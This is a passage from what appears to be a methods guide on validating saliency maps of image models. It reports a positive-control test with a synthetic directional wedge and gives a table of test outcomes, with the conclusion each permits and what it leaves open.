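As a positive control, Tan and colleagues also mixed a synthetic map centred on the target with a wedge that pointed 90 degrees away from it. The compass followed the wedge in 63 percent of cases when the wedge made up 30 percent of the mixture, and in 88 percent of cases when it made up half. The test could therefore detect a strong directional pattern, but it might miss a weak one.

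### Outcomes and permitted conclusions

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The maps of different photographs are mostly alike | The maps share a pattern on this dataset | Whether it comes from the photographs, the method or the model |
| Untrained networks give centred maps of noise | The architecture or the method favours the centre | How much of this remains after training |
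| The map beats the uniform null but not the Gaussian | The test found no information beyond position | Whether a larger or less centred set of images would show some |
| The map beats the mean map but not maps from random weights | The map depends on the image | Whether it reflects anything the model learned |
| The map beats every null on object masks | The map locates objects better than position does, and training helps | Whether the model relied on the objects |
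| The map beats every null on occlusion effects | The map helps to predict which regions affect the model's output | Whether the result depends on how the regions were covered |
| The content moves, the map stays, and the class score holds | The map contains a fixed pattern that does not match the model's behaviour | Whether the method or the architecture causes it |
| The content moves, the map stays, and the class score falls | The model's answer depends on position | Whether the map describes that dependence accurately |
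| The test misses planted evidence | Failure to beat a null means nothing in this test | Everything the test was supposed to decide |
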